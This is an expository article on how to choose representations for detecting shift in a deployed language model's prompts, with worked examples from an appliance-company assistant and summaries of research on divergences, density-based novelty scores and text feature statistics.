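# Choosing a representation space for measuring shift in language model inputs

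## What it means for a model's inputs to shift

Developers test a language model on one collection of prompts, and users then send it another. The two may start out alike and grow different as new people arrive or as regular users learn what the model can do. Input shift is a difference between the probability distributions behind the earlier and the later prompts. Operators look for it because test results on the old prompts may not hold for the new ones. Because prompts are text and statistical comparison requires numbers, every monitor first converts each prompt into numbers in a representation space.

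Suppose an assistant answers customers' questions for a company that sells kitchen appliances. Its builders tested it on real questions of a sentence or two, such as "Where is my order?" and "How do I descale the kettle?" Six months later, many customers paste in a whole warranty or a long email thread and ask what it means for them. The inputs have clearly shifted in length, but perhaps hardly at all in topic, since people still ask about orders, refunds and kettles.

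Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, saw something similar in the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 6,000, with users supplying codebases, documents and transcripts. Programming requests, which often ran past 20,000 tokens, accounted for most of the growth, while prompt lengths in other categories stayed fairly flat.

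### What can change

In this section, x is a prompt and y is its correct answer. The reference sample contains prompts that represent normal or expected use and is drawn from a distribution p, while the current sample contains recent prompts and is drawn from a distribution q. Input shift means that p(x) and q(x) differ. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), an early study of shift detection on images, uses p(x) = q(x) as the null hypothesis. Rejecting it does not necessarily indicate a problem, because distributions shift all the time and the shifts are often harmless.

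Input shift is called covariate shift when the distribution of prompts, p(x), changes but the distribution of correct answers given the prompt, p(y|x), does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". The pasted warranties are probably covariate shift too, because the correct reading of a warranty does not depend on how many customers paste one. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) treats changes in user prompts after deployment as covariate shift and singles out small models with a dedicated user base, such as customer-service models, as exposed to it.

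Now suppose the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. Customers send the same questions in the same proportions, but some of the old answers are now wrong. This is concept shift, a change in p(y|x). Here p(x) has stayed the same, so no comparison of prompts will reveal the shift. Concept shift can also come with a change in p(x), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives an unfamiliar medical abbreviation and a block of XML as examples of covariate shift, and a negative word that slang turns into praise as an example of concept shift.

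In label shift, the mix of correct answers changes, but the distribution of prompts for each answer stays the same. If a faulty batch of kettles triples the share of customers who should return theirs, the overall distribution of prompts, p(x), also changes. A monitor that uses only prompts can detect this change but can't distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

Researchers have not settled on terms for these shifts. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with the first attempt to standardise the vocabulary, in 2012, under the umbrella term "dataset shift", and reports that new terms have appeared since. People who work on data streams commonly call all such shifts "concept drift", according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020).

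Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on how much of the prompt the representation keeps. Suppose the refund period is 14 days for goods bought online and 30 for goods bought in a shop, and a monitor records only "refund question". If the share of online buyers grows, the usual right answer to a "refund question" changes, although the right answer to each full prompt stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows by example and by analysis that covariate shift may no longer hold after a transformation that loses information.

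The model can also change while the prompts stay the same. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) distinguishes among a provider's silent updates, drift in the inputs, and the loss of quality as prompts grow longer. The appliance company could have all three problems at once and see only that the answers had got worse.

Holding the prompt fixed isolates changes in the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models. They compared the log-probabilities of the reply's first token and flagged 37 suspected changes. The providers they asked did not confirm any specific change, though one said it makes changes regularly.

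*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the same question as a hypothesis test on the model's parameters. The changes it lists include further training, storing the weights at lower precision, and editing the system prompt, which is the instructions an operator places before each conversation. The last of these is ambiguous, because an edited system prompt looks like a changed model to an outside customer but is a change in x to the operator, who can log everything the model reads.

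*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) adds retrieved documents, tools, user feedback and refusal policy as possible sources of drift, and stresses that later prompts depend on earlier responses. If a model becomes terser, users may ask more follow-up questions, and the change in the model then appears as input shift. Anyone building a monitor has to decide whether x covers the user's first message, the whole conversation, or all the text that reaches the model.

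### The four steps of a monitor

Monitors differ in almost every detail and still share a procedure:

1. Choose a reference sample.
2. Map every prompt, reference and current, into a representation space.
3. Compute a distance between the two samples, or a score for a single prompt.
4. Compare the result with a threshold.

In a crude version, the appliance company uses 1,000 prompts from the launch month as its reference and represents each prompt by its word count. The distance is the difference in mean word count between those prompts and 1,000 recent ones. To set the threshold, the company can draw many random pairs of samples from the launch month alone and take the difference that only 5% of the pairs exceed.

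The same traffic can differ from one reference and match another, so the choice of reference determines what a monitor measures. Seegmiller and Preum use the prompts that a model saw in fine-tuning. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, compare live traffic at Microsoft with the company's offline evaluation sets to check whether the tests still resemble real use. A reference that moves with the traffic can hide gradual shifts. For example, a monitor that compares each day with the day before may never detect a slow growth in prompt length.

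A threshold is necessary because two samples from one source never match exactly. Seegmiller and Preum compared 1,000 earlier prompts with 1,000 later ones from WildChat, a collection of prompts that users sent to OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. On MAUVE, a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, samples from different periods averaged 0.54. This is a large departure, since random pairs of samples from the same collection averaged 0.96. In 30 pairs of prompts that the researchers read by hand, the later ones tended to be longer and more structured, with explicit formatting instructions.

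For a monitor that runs continuously, Xie writes the last step as an alarm time,

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b}.

Each completed interaction yields a score Z, and W_t is a statistic computed from the scores so far. The alarm goes off the first time W_t exceeds a threshold b, which the operator picks to keep false alarms rare.

People find the reference and the threshold hard to set in practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on views gathered at workshops held by the US standards institute NIST, lists baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice. There is also little evidence from live use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) identifies 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine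 evaluate monitoring in live production.

### A changed population or an unusual prompt

Inputs can be new because the population of prompts has changed or because a single prompt is unusual. A two-sample test checks for a change in the population by assessing whether two samples plausibly come from the same distribution. To judge a single prompt, an operator needs a novelty score, which measures how much that prompt differs from the reference sample.

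A population of inputs can shift without any input being novel, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the reference sample holds 900 short questions and 100 pasted documents, and the current sample holds 500 of each. Every pasted document in the current sample resembles many in the reference sample, so a sensible novelty score flags none of them. But the population has plainly changed. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if both samples had the same proportions, is about 381. Without a shift, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

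Now suppose the current sample holds 899 short questions, 100 documents and one long string of encoded characters. That string resembles nothing in the reference sample and should get a high novelty score. But a test on the shares of each kind of prompt cannot distinguish a change of one prompt in a thousand from chance.

Rabanser and colleagues also distinguish shift in a population from anomalies in single examples. Their problem becomes anomaly detection when there is only one test example, and their population-level framework cannot decide whether a given example is in or out of distribution. An operator who wants to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, has to judge prompts one at a time, but an operator who wants to know whether last year's evaluation still applies needs to look at the population of prompts.

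Some systems monitor both the inputs and the model's decisions for shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a design for language models that choose from a list of options, measures how far each input lies from its nearest neighbours in a pool of reference inputs. It also runs tests on the stream of decisions, one of which compares how often the model predicted each label over 50 decisions with that label's reference frequency.

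### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose staff at the appliance company sort 1,050 prompts by hand into 1,000 normal ones and 50 novel ones, of a kind the reference sample lacks. A novelty score with a certain threshold flags 40 of the novel prompts and 20 of the normal ones. Its recall, the share of novel prompts it catches, is 40/50, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of normal prompts it wrongly flags, is 20/1,000, or 2%.

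With a false positive rate of two per cent, most flags can be false when novel prompts are rare. Only a third of the 60 flags in this sample are false, but if 100,000 prompts arrive in a day of live traffic and one in a thousand is novel, the same detector catches 80 novel prompts and flags 1,998 normal ones.

Lowering the threshold increases recall but also false positives. AUROC summarizes a score's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The 50 novel and 1,000 normal prompts make 50,000 pairs. If the novel prompt scores higher in 46,000 of them, counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.92; chance is 0.5. Two scores with an AUROC of 0.92 can still differ at the false positive rate that matters. At a rate of 2%, one might catch 40 of the 50 novel prompts and the other 15.

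False alarms in a two-sample test are counted per comparison, not per prompt. A company that runs one test a day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if its traffic never changes. *SHIFT-JEV* instead limits false alarms over entire streams, using simulation to set each alarm level so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise one.

### The representations and who can compute them

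Three parties might want to monitor the same model. An API customer sends prompts to someone else's model and gets answers. An open-weights host runs a downloaded model on machines it controls. The developer trained the model and often serves it too.

| Representation | What a prompt becomes | Who can compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts and simple text features | Counts of its words, or measures such as its length | Anyone who may read the prompts |
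| Assigned categories | Labels such as topic or intent, from a classifier or a language model | Anyone who may read the prompts or run a classifier on them |
| Perplexity | A number for how much the text surprises a language model | Anyone who may read the prompts, using an open model; with the deployed model, usually only its host or developer |
| Embeddings | A vector from a separate model trained to place similar texts near each other | Anyone who may read the prompts |
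| Activations | The internal vectors that the deployed model computes while reading | The host of open weights and the developer |
| Outputs | The model's answer, or the probabilities behind it | All three for the answer; API customers get probabilities from some endpoints only |

The last row is more restrictive than it may look. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, and of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Those endpoints gave between 5 and 20 values for each token of the reply, a small part of the model's vocabulary. Xie argues that, because of such limits, monitoring should start from the observable record of prompts and responses, with internal representations as an optional refinement. That is sound advice for an API customer, but someone hosting an open-weight model has less reason to follow it.

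A model's owner cannot always read the prompts users send. Levit and colleagues work on a Microsoft product with hundreds of millions of users, and privacy rules bar them from reading what those users type. A language model inside the protected environment assigns each interaction values along 21 dimensions, such as intent and formality, and only these values leave that environment. Rao and colleagues report that contractual privacy commitments to enterprise customers may also stop a company from sharing its activity logs.

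In the OpenRouter study, Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to prompt text either. They could tell from token counts alone that prompts were growing, but for topics they relied on a classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of prompts. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so if a customer pastes a long warranty and types a question below it, the classifier's input doesn't include the question.

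## How the representation decides which changes are visible

OpenRouter's topic classifier misses any question below a long pasted document, so its labels stay the same when those questions change. No test on the labels can detect such a change, however many prompts the operator collects. Other representations lose other information, and a theorem from information theory applies to all of them.

### A map can hide a shift but cannot create one

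Let T be the map that turns a prompt x into its representation T(x), such as its word count. If reference prompts have the distribution p and current prompts have the distribution q, their word counts have distributions of their own, p_T and q_T. Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions with an f-divergence,

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)),

where the sum runs over all prompts and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero when p and q are the same. Setting f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of prompts.

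The data-processing inequality states that D_f(p_T, q_T) ≤ D_f(p, q) for every map T. As *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains, transforming the data can only reduce the ability to tell the two distributions apart. The proof is short for total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. Suppose T maps each prompt to its word count. Any set of word counts, such as "more than 200", then corresponds to a set of prompts, namely those with more than 200 words. The difference in probability is the same for both sets, so it can't exceed the largest difference over all sets of prompts.

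So if the word counts come from different distributions, the prompts do too. Two samples of word counts, however, can differ by chance even when their distributions are the same. The inference also assumes that the operator applies the same T to both samples. A company that upgrades its topic classifier in June and compares June's labels with May's may see a shift even if the prompts haven't changed. It can avoid this by running the new classifier on May's prompts as well.

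A shift can be large and still leave no trace in a reasonable representation. Suppose the appliance company's prompts are about orders or repairs, in a casual or a formal style:

| Kind of prompt | Reference share | Current share |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, casual | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Orders, formal | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Repairs, casual | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Repairs, formal | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Half the prompts are about orders and half are casual, both before and after the shift. A monitor that records only topic or only style therefore has nothing to detect, and neither testing the two separately nor using a larger sample helps. But casual questions about orders and formal ones about repairs together rose from 50% of prompts to 80%, and the total variation distance between the joint distributions of topic and style before and after is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.3.

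Recording every combination is impractical. Even if each of the 21 dimensions in the Microsoft system had only two values, there would be more than two million combinations, most of them empty in any sample. Testing the 210 pairs of dimensions is feasible and would catch a shift like the one in the table, but would miss one that appears only in combinations of three.

The choice of f also matters. Total variation is 0.009 whether a rare kind of prompt grows from 0.1% to 1% of traffic or a common kind grows from 50% to 50.9%. The hockey-stick divergence with its factor set to 2 counts only the amount by which a current share exceeds twice the reference share, which is 0.008 for the rare kind and zero for the common one. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) built two-sample tests from a range of f-divergences and found that different ones are sensitive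 to different local differences.

### Why a smaller representation can detect more

A representation that keeps everything about the inputs also keeps a lot of random variation, which matters in practice because an operator has only samples. The data-processing inequality seems to support keeping everything, but it applies to the full distributions, which the operator doesn't have.

Suppose refund questions grow from 20% to 25% of traffic, and the company compares 1,000 reference prompts with 1,000 current ones using a chi-squared test at the 5% level. With two categories, "refund" and "other", the test detects the change about 76% of the time. Suppose the company instead uses 100 equally common categories, 20 of them about refunds, and all the refund categories grow in the same proportion. The total variation is still 0.05, but the test detects the change only about 13% of the time, because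 chance variation across the 100 counts obscures it.

Something similar happens with vectors. Telling current prompts from reference prompts is a classification problem with two classes, and Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, worked out a simple case of such a problem. Their two classes are round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ. The classifier estimates each centre from N examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. When d is large, its error rate is approximately

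Φ( −√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and S, the squared length of μ divided by the variance in each direction, measures how well separated the clouds are. The dimension d appears only in terms that shrink as N grows. With S = 2.25 and 100 examples per class, going from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000 reduces the error from about 26% to about 20%. With unlimited examples the error is 6.7% in either case, and the benefit disappears. Turgeman and Tirer proved that, with equal numbers of examples in each class, the reduction helps for every finite N.

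Their reduction keeps the whole line joining the two centres. A reduction that removed this line would leave the classifier no more accurate than chance. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) shows that, for two-sample tests based on kernels (similarity functions) or on distances between pairs of points, the chance of detecting a real difference falls polynomially with dimension if the difference doesn't grow as dimensions are added.

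It is hard to know which dimensions to keep. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied this with image classifiers, scoring each image by how far its internal features lay from those of normal images. When they kept only the components that worked best for a given set of novel images, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the novel images to find those components, and components that helped with one novel dataset made detection worse on others.

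Sometimes a representation lacks the dimensions needed to detect a change. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. Distance in feature space detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Increasing scale helped only slowly. On one difficult set of novel images, any score computed from the features of even the largest model they tried would have an error of more than 5%.

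### Distances depend on units

A change of representation can also alter which prompts look most novel, even when it loses no information. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each averaging zero in the reference sample, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. One prompt lies at (2, 0) and another at (0, 0.5). Their distances from the reference mean are 2 and 0.5, so the first looks more novel. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changes the distances to 2 and 5, which reverses the ranking.

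There is a good argument for dividing by the spread here. If the coordinates are normally distributed, about 5% of reference prompts lie at least two standard deviations from the mean along the wider one, while fewer than one in a million lie at least five standard deviations from the mean along the narrower one. Mahalanobis distance applies the same correction when coordinates are correlated.

An operator who flags inputs with low probability density under a model of the reference data can get different results after a nonlinear change of coordinates, even if the model is accurate. Linear changes, such as a change of units, don't cause this problem. Dividing a coordinate by a constant multiplies every density by the same factor, so the point with the lowest density stays the same.

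### Why a perfect density model does not settle what is novel

The scale used to record prompt length can change which prompts look improbable. Suppose the density of lengths is 0.002 per token near 10 tokens and 0.00002 per token near 5,000 tokens. By this measure, the long prompt is a hundred times less probable than the short one. But many people would record length on a logarithmic scale. Changing to the natural logarithm multiplies the density by the length, which gives 0.02 for the short prompt and 0.1 for the long one, so the short prompt is now less probable. This happens even though the prompts are the same and anyone can convert the logarithms back into token counts.

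In general, if T is invertible and smooth,

p_T(T(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of T's derivatives and its determinant measures how much T stretches the space around x. Stretching a region thins out its density, and squeezing it raises the density.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use this formula to argue that anomaly detection methods that flag low density violate a basic principle. The principle is that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, rewriting the same information in different coordinates should not change whether an input counts as anomalous. A classifier of cats and dogs meets this standard, since a perfect classifier for one image format can be converted into a perfect classifier for any other format that preserves the information.

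Methods that flag low-density points as anomalies can fail badly, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. A suitable change of coordinates turns almost any continuous distribution into a uniform one, where every point has the same density. More generally, one can choose nearly any positive score s(x) in advance and find coordinates in which the density at each point equals that score. Stretching one coordinate at the rate p(x)/s(x) achieves this, because dividing p(x) by the stretch leaves s(x). With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So an operator who knows that the embeddings follow a standard Gaussian still doesn't know that the points far from the centre are the anomalous ones.

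An ordinary choice of coordinates can greatly change which inputs a monitor flags. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) used simulated particle collisions, each described by two masses. They fitted one density model to the masses and another to their logarithms, then flagged the least probable 1% of collisions under each. The two selections overlapped by only about 20%.

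The argument applies directly to embeddings and activations, which are continuous. Text is discrete, and renaming a string does not change its probability, but grouping strings differently can change whether they fall into a common or a rare category. For example, refund questions are common as one category with 20% of traffic, but if the company splits them into 20 categories of 1% each, every refund question falls into a rare category. Le Lan and Dinh point to the division of text into tokens as a similarly arbitrary choice.

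Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that truly novel inputs have zero density under the reference distribution, and that this density remains zero in any coordinates. They argue that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles is wrong when it gives high density to pictures of house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make every density positive. For prompts, the objection seems to help only in extreme cases, because people type such varied things into a chat window that it is hard to say the old population of users would never have sent a particular strange request.

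### Choosing coordinates for a purpose, or comparing two densities

One response is to accept that choosing coordinates involves a judgement about what matters, and to make it deliberately. The appliance company should measure length in tokens if it worries that long documents exceed what its model can handle, but it should probably leave length out if it wants to notice new topics. Kasieczka and colleagues also recommend trying several coordinate systems, since none is best for every kind of anomaly.

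The other response is to use the ratio q(x)/p(x) instead of p(x) alone. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, which cancels. An invertible map also leaves every f-divergence unchanged, because f-divergences are built from this ratio. An operator can estimate the ratio without estimating either density by training a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives a probability h(x) that x is a current prompt, the estimated ratio is h(x)/(1 − h(x)).

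Kasieczka and colleagues compared this approach with density-based scores on artificial data. Normal points came from a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at (0, 0) and anomalies from one centred at (1, 1). A density model and an autoencoder (which scores points by how poorly it can compress and rebuild them) did reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed in coordinates that made the normal data uniform, and in a third coordinate system they ranked anomalies as more normal than the normal points. The classifier, trained on a normal sample and a mixed sample with 10% anomalies, performed the same in all three coordinate systems.

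Ratios can also detect novel data better than a perfect density model in the same coordinates. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and novel data follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the normal distribution exactly gives an AUROC of 0.86 when its density is used as the score. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the normal data badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92. The misplaced model's density falls steadily from left to right, so it ranks points in the same order as the ratio does. The exact model does worse because it also gives low density to normal points well below zero, where novel points hardly ever occur.

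A ratio needs a second distribution. In a two-sample comparison, the current sample comes from that distribution, q. When an operator must judge a single prompt, q is unknown, and the operator has to guess what novel prompts look like. Zhang and colleagues proved that no score for single inputs can beat chance against every possible alternative, so the operator can't avoid this guess. For example, suppose the reference distribution consists of 100 equally likely questions, and a faulty script starts sending one of them over and over. Each copy is as probable under the reference distribution as any ordinary prompt, so a density score can't distinguish the copies from ordinary prompts. A two-sample test would easily detect the repetition.

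### Semantic and background features in text

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) worked out which changes in a text classifier's inputs two common novelty scores can detect. They divide a text's features into semantic features, which help to predict its label, and background features, which don't. In a film review labelled positive or negative, words such as "best" are semantic and the word "movie" is background, so moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. A semantic shift occurs, for example, when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, which belongs to none of its classes.

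One of the scores is perplexity, which is high when a text surprises a language model. The other is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its preferred label, with low confidence suggesting novelty. Write s for the semantic features and b for the background ones. Arora and colleagues assume that the two are independent and that b has the same distribution for every label y. Then

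p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y).

The factor p(b | y) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the label probabilities are normalized. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore doesn't depend on the background features, and by the data-processing inequality no analysis of that confidence can recover a shift in them. Perplexity depends on both the background features and the features that predict the label.

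They first checked this in a simulation where they knew the true density and the best possible classifier. Each point had 200 coordinates and belonged to one of two Gaussian clouds. To simulate semantic shifts, they made 40 coordinates semantic and 160 background, then varied how many semantic features the novel points shared with the normal ones. Confidence generally detected these shifts better than density did, presumably because the background coordinates added noise to the density. When they instead moved both clouds along the background coordinates, confidence stayed at chance however far the clouds moved, while density detected the larger shifts.

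The experiments on real text used two models from 2019, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and RoBERTa (110 million). GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the normal texts to compute perplexity, and RoBERTa was fine-tuned to classify them. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve. The 14 pairs of datasets cover news and encyclopedia topics, film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), business reviews (Yelp), and sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other (SNLI, MNLI and RTE). The last two columns give AUROC.

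| Shift | Normal texts | Novel texts | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | News, 5 most frequent classes | News, other classes | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Semantic | DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Background | SST-2 | Yelp | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| Background | IMDB | Yelp | 0.779 | 0.671 |
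| Background | Yelp | SST-2 | 0.989 | 0.859 |
| Background | Yelp | IMDB | 0.866 | 0.618 |
| Background | SNLI | RTE | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| Background | SNLI | MNLI | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| Background | RTE | SNLI | 0.812 | 0.451 |
| Background | RTE | MNLI | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| Background | MNLI | SNLI | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| Background | MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 |

Confidence did better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. The semantic result is less well supported because it rests on only two pairs. In tests that directly varied the size of each shift, perplexity improved with the length of the unrelated text appended to film reviews, and confidence improved with the number of news classes moved from the normal set to the novel one.

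A low detection score for confidence isn't always a failure. The classifier trained on SST-2 labelled 93.8% of SST-2 reviews and 92.0% of IMDB reviews correctly, so high confidence on IMDB was justified. An operator who only wants warning of wrong answers might prefer a score that ignores a shift that barely affects accuracy. But the classifier trained on SNLI lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy on RTE, and perplexity detected that shift much better than confidence did.

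Both scores did poorly on most of eight further datasets that other researchers had designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses. Perplexity fell far below chance on three of them, to 0.045 on one, because the novel texts usually had lower perplexity than the normal ones. These novel texts are repetitive, in one case because "and true is true" was added five times, and repetition is easy for language models to predict. Yet a simple classifier using word counts, trained on both normal and novel examples, reached at least 0.973 on seven of the eight datasets, so word counts were enough to distinguish the two kinds of text in those seven.

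Later work supports the split but complicates the account of which models miss which shifts. Arora and colleagues had already found that a RoBERTa with 355 million parameters closed much of the gap with perplexity on IMDB against Yelp, perhaps because larger classifiers retain some background features. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, found that fine-tuning a model on the normal texts helps it detect semantic shifts but severely harms its detection of other shifts. They got good results on both by combining scores from representations before and after fine-tuning. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), which uses the same two categories, reports near-perfect detection of texts from other domains with models that have had no fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested confidence and similar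 scores on BART, another language model of RoBERTa's generation, trained on MNLI. The scores missed more than 95% of SNLI examples at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones.

The split is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which has no fixed set of labels. Formality is background when the task is to judge whether a review is positive, but it becomes semantic when a user asks for a reply in the same tone. The assumption that semantic and background features are independent also rules out some real shifts. In the appliance company's table, topic and style each kept their old distribution and only the link between them changed, so the shift belongs to neither category.

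## Word counts, simple text features and assigned categories

Word counts, prompt lengths and topic labels are cruder than vectors from a neural network, but a person can read them. When a shift is detected, the operator can see that the word "warranty" appears three times as often or that some prompts are now in German, and can decide whether the change matters.

### Length, language and words

The simplest features describe a prompt's form, such as its length, its language or whether it contains code. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that monitoring tools for language models have settled on two statistics for such features. For a continuous measure such as length, the tools use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative shares. If 80% of the appliance company's launch-month prompts have at most 30 words, against 55% of recent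 ones, and no other length gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.25. For a discrete feature such as language, they use the Population Stability Index, Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i), where p_i and q_i are the shares of category i in the reference and current samples.

An operator can also count every word in each sample and compare the frequencies. This discards word order, so "Cancel my refund and keep the order" and "Cancel the order and keep my refund" have identical counts despite their opposite meanings. Counting n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, preserves some word order. For example, only the first request contains the pair "cancel my". However, 5,000 words can form 25 million pairs, most of which will be rare or absent in any sample.

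TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) gives each prompt a vector in which unusual words weigh more. In its basic form, a word's entry is its count in the prompt multiplied by ln(N/n), where N is the number of reference prompts and n is the number that contain the word. If 900 of 1,000 reference prompts contain "the" and 10 contain "descale", each "the" adds 0.11 and each "descale" adds 4.6. The operator has to compute these weights once and apply them to both samples. A word that never occurs in the reference sample has no finite weight, and common software skips it, so the comparison can miss a new product name.

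### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The usual way to compare two sets of word or category frequencies is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions p and q with the midpoint m = (p + q)/2, it is

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

H is Shannon entropy, measured in bits. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 bit when they have no word in common. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, interpret the divergence as the average information that one randomly drawn word provides about which of the two samples it came from. The square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, satisfies the triangle inequality.

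Suppose half of the company's reference prompts are about orders, half are about repairs and none are about recipes, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). In the current sample the shares are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the midpoint is (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). Then

- H(m) = 1.406 bits
- H(p) = 1 bit
- H(q) = 1.5 bits
- JSD = 1.406 − 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.156 bits

and the distance is √0.1556, or about 0.394.

Recipes account for 0.125 of the 0.156 bits, and the fall in repairs accounts for the other 0.031. *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) shows that an item present in only one sample contributes its average frequency across the two samples, here 0.125. If a quarter of the prompts had moved from orders to repairs, with no new category, the total variation would still be 0.25, but the divergence would be only 0.049 bits. The Population Stability Index also responds to new categories, but it divides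 by the reference share, which is zero for recipes. Software replaces the zero with a small number, and the result depends on which number it uses. A share of 0.001 gives an index of about 1.5, and 0.0001 gives about 2.1.

### Rare words, sample size and cut-offs

Two samples from the same source still have a positive divergence, because chance makes their frequencies differ. With 20 common categories and 1,000 prompts in each sample, the average is about 0.007 bits, which is negligible. The effect is much larger for words, because a few words are very common and a huge number are rare. Gerlach and colleagues drew pairs of samples of about 100,000 words from a single distribution modelled on English books and got a divergence of about 0.1 bits. That is two-thirds of the figure in the recipes example, even though there was no shift. For a distribution with few rare items, the divergence was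 about 0.001 bits.

Collecting more text reduces the error only slowly. In one simulated word distribution, the error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much text. Even in a comparison of English from different years, with about a billion words a year, chance accounted for roughly a tenth of the measured divergence.

Gerlach and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the measured divergence with a baseline. The operator pools the two samples, repeatedly draws two random samples of the original sizes from the pool, and checks how often their divergence is at least as large as the measured one. For prompts, shuffling whole prompts is better than shuffling single words, because one pasted manual may contain "kettle" 200 times, and treating these as 200 independent events would make the baseline too low.

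Another option is to drop rare words. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015) compares years using only words with a frequency above one in 100,000. But a cut-off can also remove the shift being measured. Suppose the three categories in the example are words, and the new quarter consists of 25 new words with a share of 1% each. The divergence is still 0.156 bits. A cut-off of 2% removes all 25 words, and the divergence falls to 0.021 bits once the remaining shares are rescaled to sum to one. Restricting the vocabulary to words in the reference sample has the same effect. Putting all unlisted words into a single "other" category avoids the problem here, because that category's share grows from zero to a quarter.

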